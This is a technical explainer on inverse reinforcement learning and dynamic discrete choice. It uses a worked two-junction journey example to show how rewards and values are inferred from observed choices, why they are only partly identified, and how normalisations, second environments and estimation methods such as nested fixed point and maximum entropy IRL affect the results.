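# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring costs or values from observed behaviour

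## What is the difference between inferring a cost and inferring a value?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker wants from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number for how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer sees the behaviour and must infer the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Kalman had posed a version of it for control theory in 1964, according to course slides from McGill University (2024). Since the 1980s, economists have used much the same mathematics in dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices.

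An observer can try to infer either rewards or values from behaviour. A reward is what one step is worth to the decision-maker, ignoring later consequences, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A value is what a step or situation is worth when later consequences are included. Someone who walks down a dull street to reach a good café gets little reward from the street but places a fair value on being there because it leads to the café. An observer who mistakes that value for a reward will wrongly conclude that the person likes dull streets.

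### Rewards, policies and values

Economists and machine-learning researchers both describe the decision-maker's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), dynamics p(s′|s,a) and a discount γ. The dynamics are the probabilities that action a leads from state s to each possible next state s′. The discount is a number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A policy π(a|s) is the probability of taking each action in each state.

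A journey home with two decisions shows how these parts fit together. At junction A, the traveller can go directly home, for a reward of −2, or go to junction B, for a reward of −1. At B, the traveller can walk home, for a reward of 0, or take the bus home, for a reward of −1. Each action always leads to its destination, and the journey ends at home. There is no discount (γ = 1), which is acceptable because the journey takes at most two steps. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the discount be below 1 or the number of steps be finite.

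The state value V(s) is the expected total of present and future rewards from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better or worse the action is than the state's value. For a decision-maker who always takes the best action, the Bellman equation ties values to rewards:

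Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × [sum over s′ of p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the actions available in s

The forward problem is to find the values and the policy from a given reward and dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that when γ is below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and that repeated substitution from any starting guess converges on it. For the journey home, we can find the values by working backwards from the end. Walking is the better choice at B, so V(B) = 0. Going via B is then worth −1 + 0 = −1, which is better than −2, so V(A) = −1. The traveller therefore always goes via B and then walks.

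### Choice that looks random

Recorded behaviour is seldom like that. People whom the observer has filed under the same state do different things, and under the equation above a single bus ride has probability zero. Rawat and Rust describe this as a problem of statistical degeneracy, since the model has no way to explain the variation. The usual remedy is to put a smooth function in place of the maximum. The equation for Q stays as it was, and the other line becomes

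V(s) = log [sum over a of exp Q(s,a)]

with the natural logarithm. This is the soft Bellman equation. The policy that goes with it is the softmax rule,

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / [sum over a′ of exp Q(s,a′)] = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

A policy of this form is soft-optimal, meaning that better actions are more likely but never certain. The last expression shows that the advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability, which many inference methods use. The general formulas include a noise scale σ, which divides every Q inside the exponentials and multiplies the logarithm. As σ approaches zero, the soft equation becomes the ordinary one. With σ = 1, as here, the soft value exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

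Economists explain softmax choice by supposing that the decision-maker knows things the observer does not, such as that it is raining or that the traveller has a heavy bag. The model adds a private shock to the reward of each action, drawn afresh at every decision from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) with mean zero. The traveller sees the shocks and takes the best action given them, so the choice looks random only to the observer. The Gumbel distribution keeps the mathematics short. The probability that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables falls below some number is the product of the separate probabilities, and this product gives another Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the log of the summed exponentials of the original means. The expected value of the best option is therefore the soft V(s), and the probability that a given action is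 best is its softmax probability.

Machine-learning researchers usually derive the same result by assuming a preference for randomness. The traveller has no private information and receives a bonus at every step equal to the entropy of the policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The traveller picks the probabilities that maximise the average Q plus this bonus. With the probabilities constrained to add up to one, the maximum occurs where log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) minus a constant that is the same for every action, which is again the softmax rule. Substituting this rule into the average Q plus entropy gives the soft V(s).

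Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the two results side by side. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has weight one, the same reward and discount produce the same action values and the same policy. No record of states and actions, however long, can then decide between the two accounts. (Shocks with some other mean shift all the action values by one constant and leave the policy alone.)

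So the choice between them has to rest on plausibility. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to what it gets them. They mention one defence, from Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information about the options, but that result covers a single choice and would need to be extended to cover a sequence. Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus only as a device that lets the observer treat poor actions as random mistakes. This interpretation is common and convenient, but it fits the formula poorly, because the soft value counts an extra option as a gain, and someone who boards the bus by mistake has gained nothing from its being there.

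### The junction worked through

Both actions at B end the journey, so their action values are just their rewards, 0 for walking and −1 for the bus. Hence

V(B) = log(exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 0.313

and, one step earlier,

Q(A, via B) = −1 + 0.313 = −0.687

Q(A, direct) = −2

V(A) = log(exp(−0.687) + exp(−2)) = −0.449

The advantage of "via B" is −0.687 + 0.449 = −0.238, and exp(−0.238) is 0.79. The traveller goes via B 79% of the time.

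| State | Action | Reward | Action value Q | Advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | via B | −1 | −0.687 | −0.238 | 79% |
| A | direct | −2 | −2 | −1.551 | 21% |
| B | walk | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | 73% |
| B | bus | −1 | −1 | −1.313 | 27% |

B has a positive value even though no reward in the example is above zero. On the economists' account, this is because the traveller finds out at B which way home suits better that day. On days when the traveller walks, the private shock in favour of walking averages 0.313. On days when the traveller takes the bus, the shock in its favour averages 1.313, and adding the reward of −1 again gives 0.313. On the entropy account, the average reward at B is −0.269, because the traveller takes the bus 27% of the time. Adding the entropy of a 73/27 split, which is 0.582, gives 0.313.

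Suppose an observer knew all the step rewards and predicted the choice at A by applying the softmax rule to just the two step rewards there, −1 and −2. The predicted share of journeys via B would be exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or 73%. This is six percentage points too low because it ignores the value of having two ways on from B. Without the bus, V(B) would fall to log(exp(0)) = 0, the value of "via B" would equal its step reward of −1, and the share of journeys through B would drop from 79% to 73%, although nothing at A had changed. The bus makes B more attractive even though most people who get there will walk.

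Comparing complete paths also gives the 79%. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) uses toy networks much like this one to illustrate that choosing step by step with soft values is equivalent to a single softmax choice among all complete paths. The three paths in this journey are direct, with a total reward of −2; via B on foot, with −1; and via B by bus, with −2. Their exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.135, so the two paths through B have 79% of the total. The direct path and the bus path have equal rewards, so each gets 21% of journeys.

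Transport researchers apply this structure, which they call recursive logit, to real road networks. In *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025), a traveller at each node evaluates a link by adding its immediate utility to the expected maximum utility of continuing from its far end. The second term plays the same role as V(B) at the junction. With it, researchers don't have to list every possible path, and the number of paths grows rapidly with the size of the network.

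The example also shows how treating randomness as error changes the prediction. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method of 2007 treats it this way. Rawat and Rust point out that the method applies the softmax rule to the ordinary Bellman values, which assume that the decision-maker always takes the best action. At the junction those values are −1 and −2, so the method predicts 73%. This matches the step-reward prediction only because the ordinary value of B happens to be zero. The gap between 73% and 79% is not a coincidence, because a traveller who took the bus only by mistake would have no reason to favour B for its bus.

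### Running the problem backwards

Arora and Doshi (2018) state the inverse problem formally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer has a Markov decision process without its reward, and either the decision-maker's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The task is to find the reward that best explains the policy or trajectories.

An observer who has watched many journeys knows the splits, 79 to 21 at A and 73 to 27 at B. By the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between the two action values. At A this comes to 1.313, which is how much the traveller prefers going via B, all things considered. The observer can calculate it without knowing the roads. To find the step rewards, the observer must also subtract the 0.313 that B contributes, which leaves a difference of 1 between the rewards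 of the two steps. This requires knowing where "via B" leads and what the traveller can expect there, and assuming something about the rewards at B, for instance that walking home has a reward of zero. The observer therefore has to plan as the traveller does. A method that searches among rewards repeats that planning for every candidate, and even then many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell gave two uses for an inferred reward. One is to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. Kang lists examples of this use from the social sciences, such as a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to quantify the trade-off between risk and benefit implicit in them. The physicians could perhaps name the considerations that matter to them, but they would find it much harder to put a number on how one weighs against another.

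The other use is apprenticeship learning, in which an engineer builds an agent that acts as well as the expert it has watched. The inferred reward replaces one that the engineer would otherwise have to write by hand, which is harder than it sounds. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. An engineer might award a point for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, then discover that the reward doesn't account for keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. Each such addition needs a weight that has to be tuned. In the application that made the field well known, researchers instead used recordings to infer a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

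For the second use, the engineer may not need a reward at all. A copy of the expert's policy would also act as the expert does, and one can get it by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions with no model of goals. Ng and Russell preferred the reward because they thought it often provides "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy (quoted in Rawat and Rust). In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while a policy has to specify a move for every position that might arise. One of Ng and Russell's own test problems, which Jordan Alexander describes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), is a grid with a reward in only one state.

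The reward is often, but not always, the shorter description. At the junction, the policy is shorter because it takes two numbers, the 79% and the 73%, whereas the rewards take four. A reward is compact when a simple goal takes extensive planning and many actions to achieve, or when a few features determine all the rewards. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters, which researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips. Ng and Russell also called the reward the most "robust, and transferable" definition of a task. Arora and Doshi explain that a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless, whereas the reward still applies and can be used to plan again.

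A value shares features with both the reward and the policy. It gives the strength of a preference as well as its direction, as the reward does, but it also includes the results of planning, as the policy does. An agent that has the action values for A can choose by comparing −0.687 with −2, without a map. An agent that has only state values must look one step ahead, but it doesn't have to plan the whole journey. To use V(B) = 0.313 at A, it must know that "via B" leads to B and that the step has a reward of −1.

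An action value combines the reward for a step with the value of what follows, even though an observer may want to keep them apart. The −0.687 for going via B is a step reward of −1 plus 0.313 for what lies beyond. The total would be the same if the road to B had a reward of −0.687 and there were only one way on from B. An observer who has only the action values cannot tell these two situations apart. This makes no difference for predicting this traveller on these roads. But if the bus company then withdraws the service, an observer who knows the step rewards can recalculate V(B) and lower the forecast for B to 73%, while an observer with only the −0.687 will go on expecting 79%.

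## What does behaviour settle, and when does the rest matter?

The observer at the junction wants four step rewards, but the log-odds of the traveller's choices (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities) supply only two numbers. Going via B beats going direct by 1.313, and walking beats the bus by 1. Rawat and Rust point out that behaviour yields only such differences between action values in the same state. The observer can't learn from either number how good it is to be at B, because adding ten to both action values there would leave the split at B unchanged.

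With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. At the junction, two numbers are missing, one for A and one for B. (Home has a value of zero because the journey ends there.) Watching more journeys makes the estimate of 1.313 more precise but doesn't supply the missing numbers.

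### A reward that always fits

One reward fits any such record, and finding it takes no planning at all. Let the reward be the logarithm of the observed probability, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), and suppose that every state value is zero. The next state then adds nothing, so Q(s,a) = log π(a|s), and the soft value is

V(s) = log [sum over a of exp(log π(a|s))] = log [sum over a of π(a|s)] = log 1 = 0

as supposed. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the values, and the softmax rule returns exp(Q − V) = π, the observed policy. The argument needs only full support, meaning that every action has some positive probability in every state.

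This is the log-policy reward. At the junction, its values are the four advantages calculated earlier: −0.238 for "via B", −1.551 for "direct", −0.313 for "walk" and −1.313 for "bus". A traveller with these rewards would have no reason to look ahead, since every place would be worth zero on arrival. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour in one unchanging environment whether a traveller plans or has no foresight and happens to like, at each step, what a planner would choose.

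An inverse method that is free to choose any reward may only copy the policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for a standard method, fitting the reward is equivalent to behaviour cloning over a class of policies if the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of those policies. The equivalence holds on a finite sample as well as in the limit of unlimited data.

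### All the rewards that fit

The rest of the fitting rewards follow from this one. Choose any number v(s) for each state, write E[v(s′)] for its average over the next states that action a can lead to, and set

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

If the state values are v, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The log of the summed exponentials of Q(s,a) over actions is v(s), as required, and v(s) cancels in the softmax rule, which leaves π. Conversely, any reward that fits must satisfy Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s), and replacing Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] gives the same formula with v = V.

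So exactly one reward fits the policy for each way of assigning values to the states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for decision-makers with an entropy bonus. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the corresponding result for dynamic discrete choice. The policy alone carries no information about the values.

Any two rewards in this family differ by potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward of every action. The log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with the true state values as potentials, because r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) is the advantage. For "via B", the advantage is −1 + 0.313 + 0.449 = −0.238.

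Potential shaping comes from the forward problem of learning behaviour from rewards. Engineers often add extra rewards to help a learner, for instance for getting closer to a goal, and some of these additions teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that additions of the potential form leave the optimal policy unchanged. They do so because the learner gains Φ on arriving in a state and loses it on leaving, so every route from the same start adds the same total, −Φ(start). Without further assumptions about the decision problem, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

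Their theorem identifies the changes to a reward that preserve the behaviour of a decision-maker who always takes the best action, whatever the dynamics. Under one fixed set of dynamics, many more rewards fit that behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. An observer can learn more from soft-optimal behaviour, because the frequency of the second-best action shows how close its value is to that of the best. If a soft-optimal traveller takes the bus on 27% of days, the observer can infer that walking is better by 1, but if a traveller who always takes the best action never takes the bus, the observer can infer only that walking is no worse.

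### Comparing policies without the true reward

For some purposes any member of the family will do. Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, prove that, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay fixed, every fitting reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies from the same state. Writing r* for the true reward and r for any reward that fits, such as the log-policy reward, and using a superscript for the policy that the decision-maker follows,

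V^π₁(s; r*) − V^π₂(s; r*) = V^π₁(s; r) − V^π₂(s; r)

This is because the shaping terms cancel along routes, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same Φ(s) and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. At the junction, always going via B and walking earns −1 under the true reward, and always going direct earns −2. Under the log-policy reward, the totals are −0.551 and −1.551, which are also 1 apart. An engineer can therefore rank candidate policies for the same world, or find the best one, using logarithms of observed frequencies and ignoring the missing numbers.

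The theorem does not cover a world with other dynamics or another discount, and it does not justify reading the reward as a description of tastes. At the junction, the log-policy reward makes the trip to B (−0.238) look slightly more pleasant than the walk home (−0.313), although the true rewards are −1 and 0. The observer also cannot tell from choices made at A and B which of the two the traveller would rather start from. The log-policy reward gives both a value of zero, while their true values are −0.449 and 0.313.

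### Closing one road and diverting another

An observer can predict the effects of some changes to the world without the missing numbers. Suppose the council closes the footpath, which removes "walk" as an option at B. Under the true reward, V(B) falls to −1, the value of "via B" falls to −2, and the traveller is indifferent between the two roads from A. Under the log-policy reward, V(B) falls from 0 to −1.313, and the value of "via B" falls to −0.238 − 1.313 = −1.551, which is also the value of "direct". Replanning with either reward therefore gives a 50% probability of "via B". An observer who keeps the old action values instead of replanning still predicts 79%.

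Suppose instead that the footpath stays open and the council diverts the direct road to end at B, leaving its step reward unchanged. Both roads from A now lead to the same place, so only their step rewards affect the choice. Under the true reward these are −1 and −2, which gives a 73% share for "via B". Under the log-policy reward they are −0.238 and −1.551, which gives 79%, the same share as before the diversion.

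| Predicted share for "via B" | No change | "Walk" closed | "Direct" diverted to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, replanned | 79% | 50% | 73% |
| Log-policy reward, replanned | 79% | 50% | 79% |
| Action values, kept unchanged | 79% | 79% | 79% |

When the footpath closes, the remaining actions still lead where they did before. Each shaping term still matches its action's destination, so the terms cancel along every remaining route and all the fitting rewards agree. The diversion changes where "direct" leads, so its shaping term no longer matches. The −0.238 for "via B" already includes 0.313 for arriving at B, whereas the −1.551 for "direct" includes the value of arriving home, which is zero. After the diversion, "direct" should gain the same 0.313, but the log-policy reward doesn't include it.

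Economists call a prediction identified if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out whether predictions are identified for almost any change to the model. They show that behaviour after an action is removed is identified, with extra conditions if the removal also eliminates states, but that behaviour after a change in the dynamics generally is not.

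Behaviour also settles the effects of some changes to the reward but not others. If the council improves the direct road's reward by 1, every reward that fits the behaviour predicts that 58% will go via B. If the council instead halves the road's negative reward, the prediction depends on the size of that reward. The true reward of −2 becomes −1, and the prediction is again 58%, but the log-policy reward of −1.551 becomes −0.776, and the prediction is 63%. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the effects of known additive changes are identified, but that the effects of all other changes to payoffs are identified only under restrictive conditions, which researchers have to check in the data. The effect of giving one group another group's rewards, as in asking how women would work if they had men's preferences, is identified only in special cases.

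*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, reports that with several decision-makers, predictions about even known additive changes in payoffs are no longer identified. Each firm's rivals are part of the dynamics it faces, so a subsidy that changes the rivals' behaviour also changes the consequences of the firm's own actions.

Predicting how well off people will be is even harder. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that welfare can be identified only if behaviour is, and sometimes not even then. If the council rerouted the footpath and the bus that leave B so that both went to a third place, the split at B would stay at 73 to 27 whatever that place was worth, so the observer could not tell how much the traveller had lost.

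### Known rewards

The observer needs a normalisation to predict the effect of the diversion. This is an added assumption that picks one reward from the family. The oldest kind assumes that the reward of one action is already known in every state. Economists often choose an action that amounts to doing nothing or leaving, and set its reward to zero. In Rust's 1987 study of a bus garage, the action was replacing an engine, whose price was part of the model.

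If a₀ is the action with the known reward, the formula for the family, rearranged, reads

v(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ E[v(s′)]

where the average is over the states that a₀ leads to. This is an ordinary linear equation in the unknown values, and it has one solution. If the observer knows that walking has a reward of 0 and the direct road a reward of −2, then v(B) = 0 + 0.313 and v(A) = −2 + 1.551 = −0.449. The other two rewards follow: −1.313 + 0.313 = −1 for the bus, and −0.238 − 0.449 − 0.313 = −1 for "via B". (A later section covers the algorithms that do this at scale.)

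Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Both descriptions hold, for different uses. Any wrong guess about walking will still reproduce today's behaviour perfectly, and it will still give 50% if the footpath closes. After the diversion, however, the log-odds in favour of "via B" are 1.313 − v(B), so the forecast depends directly on the guess:

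| What the observer assumes at B | Implied v(B) | Predicted share for "via B" after the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk" has a reward of −1 | −0.687 | 88% |
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 79% |
| "Walk" has a reward of 0 (true) | 0.313 | 73% |
| "Bus" has a reward of 0 | 1.313 | 50% |

In the first row, the observer expects the diversion to raise the share above 79%, but it lowers it. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found in 2014 that a normalisation can reverse the sign of an estimated effect in this way when the dynamics or the discount change. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) more generally criticises researchers for stating results "under normalization", often without saying what that implies for their predictions. If a prediction varies with the normalisation, its apparent precision comes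 from the normalisation, not from the model or the data.

Setting a reward to zero in every state also assumes that the reward does not vary between states. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives the example of farmers who choose each year between corn and soybean, where last year's crop affects this year's payoff. If the researcher sets the soybean payoff to zero in every state, the estimated corn payoff combines corn's margin over soybean this year with the discounted effect of this year's choice on next year's soybean payoff. Where soybean does worse on land that has just grown soybean, planting corn now raises next year's soybean payoff, so the estimate makes corn look more profitable than it is.

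Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how serious such errors can be in a simulated industry where firms pay to enter, bear fixed costs while operating and recover a scrap value when they leave. A researcher who sets the fixed costs to zero makes operating look too profitable, and so overestimates both entry costs and scrap values to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs then looks larger than it is, and the model exaggerates how often firms will enter and exit. A researcher who instead sets the scrap value to zero gets entry costs that are too low or even negative, and may get the direction of the subsidy's effect wrong. Both models fit the observed behaviour as well as the true one does.

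The same economists then turned to real data, using Scott's 2013 model of American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. Scott had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which they treated as direct measurements of the state values, and they rejected the zeros. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, because that prediction is identified. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. No amount of choice data could have tested the zeros as the land prices did, although using those prices requires assumptions about how land markets work.

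When nobody knows a reward exactly, a weaker assumption can still narrow the forecast. Suppose the observer at the junction assumes only that no step of the journey is a pleasure, so all four rewards are zero or less. The reward for walking is v(B) − 0.313, so v(B) can be at most 0.313, and at least 73% will go via B after the diversion. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also look for a range of answers in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, arguing that choice data identify only a narrow set of predictions exactly.

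The observer may also know the average reward in each state without knowing the reward of any single action. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this average, with known weights on the actions, picks out exactly one member of the family. The weights can be the observed choice probabilities, in which case the average could come from a second dataset that records states and outcomes but not actions. A hospital, for example, might have records of how patients in each condition fared on average but not of who received which treatment. At B, an observer who knew the average reward could add the entropy of the split, as in the earlier calculation, and get the missing 0.313.

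### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Every preference between actions must then come from where they lead, so that for any two actions a and a′

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = γ × (E[v(s′)] after a − E[v(s′)] after a′)

Observed behaviour can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward, unlike the assumption of a known reward for one action. Cao and colleagues note that a state-only reward gives far more equations than unknowns, so many policies have no solution. At the junction, for example, walking and the bus both lead home, so a traveller with a state-only reward would choose each half the time. The observed split of 73 to 27 rules that out.

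If a solution exists, it is unique up to an added constant if and only if only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The test is simpler for deterministic dynamics. Two states are linked if some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second. The reward is identified up to an added constant if every state can be reached from every other by following these links.

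The condition fails when the states form two groups that the decision-maker must alternate between, such as mornings and evenings. Adding c to every morning reward and subtracting c/γ from every evening reward then leaves behaviour unchanged, because the discounted evening loss cancels the morning gain. So a person who loves mornings and hates evenings behaves just like one who feels the same about both.

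### A second environment

The observer can also replace assumptions with more observation. The diversion is informative because the rewards that fit the observed behaviour give different predictions for it. If 73% of travellers go via B after the diversion, then 1.313 − v(B) = 1, so v(B) is 0.313 and the rewards for walking and the bus are 0 and −1. Closing the footpath would have revealed nothing about the rewards, because they all give the same prediction of 50%.

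Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that an observer sees soft-optimal behaviour under the same reward in two environments, with dynamics p and p̃ or discounts γ and γ̃. The reward is identified up to an added constant if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a

forces at least one of the functions w and w̃ to be constant, where Ẽ averages over the second environment's next states. There are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions affect the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. At the junction it holds only in part. No road leads to A, so nothing that happens can reveal v(A), and the two rewards at A can still rise or fall together.

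"Sufficiently different" is a practical requirement as well as a mathematical one. Suppose the council diverts only one in ten of the travellers on the direct road. The log-odds become 1.313 − 0.1 × v(B), and the share for "via B" falls from 78.8% to 78.3%. With a thousand journeys, the sampling error in that share is about 1.3 percentage points, more than twice the effect. The reward is still mathematically identified, but a thousand journeys are too few to estimate it reliably. Cao and colleagues recommend checking for this problem by measuring how close the system of equations is to having extra solutions.

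A task with a fixed number of steps can serve in place of a second environment. Near the end, little future remains, so behaviour reflects the immediate rewards more directly. At the last step, the log-odds depend only on the rewards for that step and for the final state. Comparing that step with earlier ones shows how much future rewards influenced the earlier behaviour. Cao and colleagues, extending a theorem by Kim and others, show that this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same at every step, the reward for the final state is known and the actions are varied enough. If the dynamics are deterministic, the person can stay put at the starting state and every other state is within d steps of it, a task of d + 1 steps is long enough. The observer has to watch many complete runs, because the policy differs from step to step.

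### The noise scale and the discount

All these results take the noise scale σ and the discount γ as given. The softmax rule uses only Q/σ, so rewards of 0 and −1 with σ = 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and −2 with σ = 2. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that choices reveal only the ratio of reward to noise. Not knowing the scale doesn't affect the signs of the differences or the ranking of policies, but it means the rewards can't be read as amounts. A traveller who walks 73% of the time and takes the bus 27% may have a mild preference and little noise, or a strong preference and a lot of noise. Known prices can fix the scale. If walking is free, the bus costs £2 and nothing else distinguishes them, then σ is £2. Researchers usually assume the shape of the noise distribution too, and a different shape would imply a different difference in value for the same 73%.

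Behaviour in a single environment doesn't identify the discount factor γ either. The log-policy reward gives every state a value of zero, which discounting doesn't change, so it fits the same behaviour under every γ. Kalouptsidi and colleagues follow the usual practice and treat the discount as known. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that behaviour does identify the discount under certain restrictions on the rewards.

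The bus at the junction shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the observer assumes that the step rewards stay the same when the bus company withdraws the service. The soft value of B then falls by 0.313 under every reward that fits the behaviour, and the log-odds of choosing "via B" at A fall by γ times that amount. If the share for "via B" drops from 79% to 73%, γ is 1. If it stays at 79%, γ is 0, so the traveller at A was giving no weight to what lay beyond B.

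## How are costs inferred directly, and why is it expensive?

After fixing a discount, a noise scale and enough assumptions to single out one reward, the observer still has to find that reward. The direct method is systematic trial and error. The observer proposes a reward, solves the forward problem to find the policy it would produce, compares the predicted behaviour with the record, adjusts the reward and starts again. Solving the forward problem is the inner loop of this search, so the observer must repeat it for every proposed reward.

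Suppose the traveller at the junction cares only about how many busy roads they cross. The direct road crosses two, the road to B crosses one, the footpath crosses none, and catching the bus requires crossing one. The reward for a step is then −w times its number of crossings, so the observer has to find only the weight w. Its true value is 1, which gives the same four rewards as before. This assumption takes the place of a normalisation. The data can also contradict it, because a single weight has to reproduce both log-odds.

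For each trial weight, the inner loop works backwards from home to compute V(B) = log(1 + exp(−w)), then the choice probabilities, then the average number of crossings per journey. The recorded journeys average 1.424 crossings.

| Trial w | V(B) | Predicted share for "via B" | Predicted crossings | Predicted minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 67% | 1.667 | 0.243 |
| 1.093 | 0.289 | 80% | 1.401 | −0.022 |
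| 0.999 | 0.313 | 79% | 1.424 | 0.000 |

The first trial sets the weight on crossings to zero and predicts too many of them, so the weight has to rise. The second weight is slightly too high, and the third is almost exact. Each adjustment is the gap in the last column divided by the variance of the number of crossings among the predicted journeys, which is Newton's method for finding the maximum of a curve.

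### The nested fixed point

Rust's method for the bus garage measures fit by the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices. Rawat and Rust describe its two loops. The outer loop changes the reward's parameters to increase the likelihood. For each trial set of parameters, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation. The solution is a fixed point, a set of values that the equation leaves unchanged, so the method is called nested fixed point. Because the solution changes smoothly with the parameters, the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies, including its guarantee of efficiency in large samples.

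In 2012, Su and Judd proposed removing the nesting. Their optimiser solves for the values and the reward parameters together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint that has to hold only at the end. They reported that this was much faster. Rawat and Rust attribute the gain to the slow inner solver in the nested method used for comparison. They say that the two approaches take roughly the same time when the inner loop uses Newton's method, and that the nested one is faster on test problems with large samples.

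### Observed minus predicted totals

Machine-learning researchers came to the same loop by another route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path by its feature totals, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The reward of a path is θ·f(path), which means each total multiplied by its weight and then added up. In a deterministic network, the model gives each path the probability

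P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = sum over all paths of exp(θ·f(path))

The log-probability of an observed path is therefore θ·f(path) − log Z(θ). To see how it responds to one weight, θₖ, differentiate both terms. The first gives fₖ(path), the observed total of that feature. The second gives the sum over paths of fₖ exp(θ·f), divided by Z, which is the average of fₖ over the paths that the model predicts. So

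gradient for θₖ = observed total of feature k − predicted total of feature k

If people drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles should rise. In the junction example, θ is −w, so w rose when the model predicted too many crossings. Differentiating the log-likelihood again gives minus the variance of the predicted total, so the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere and the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

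There are usually far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the predicted totals in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes the values and the choice probabilities. The forward pass starts with all the travellers at the origin and sends them through the network according to those probabilities, counting how many reach each place. Multiplying these counts by the features gives the totals.

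The gradient has the same form when outcomes are random. The log-probability of a choice is Q(s,a) − V(s). Raising θₖ slightly raises V(s) in proportion to Fₖ(s), the expected total of feature k from s onwards, and raises Q(s,a) in proportion to the feature of the present step plus the expected Fₖ(s′). Along a trajectory, every Fₖ after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and on average they cancel. What remains is the observed total minus Fₖ at the start. (With a discount below 1, the cancellation requires weighting each step's log-probability by its discount.)

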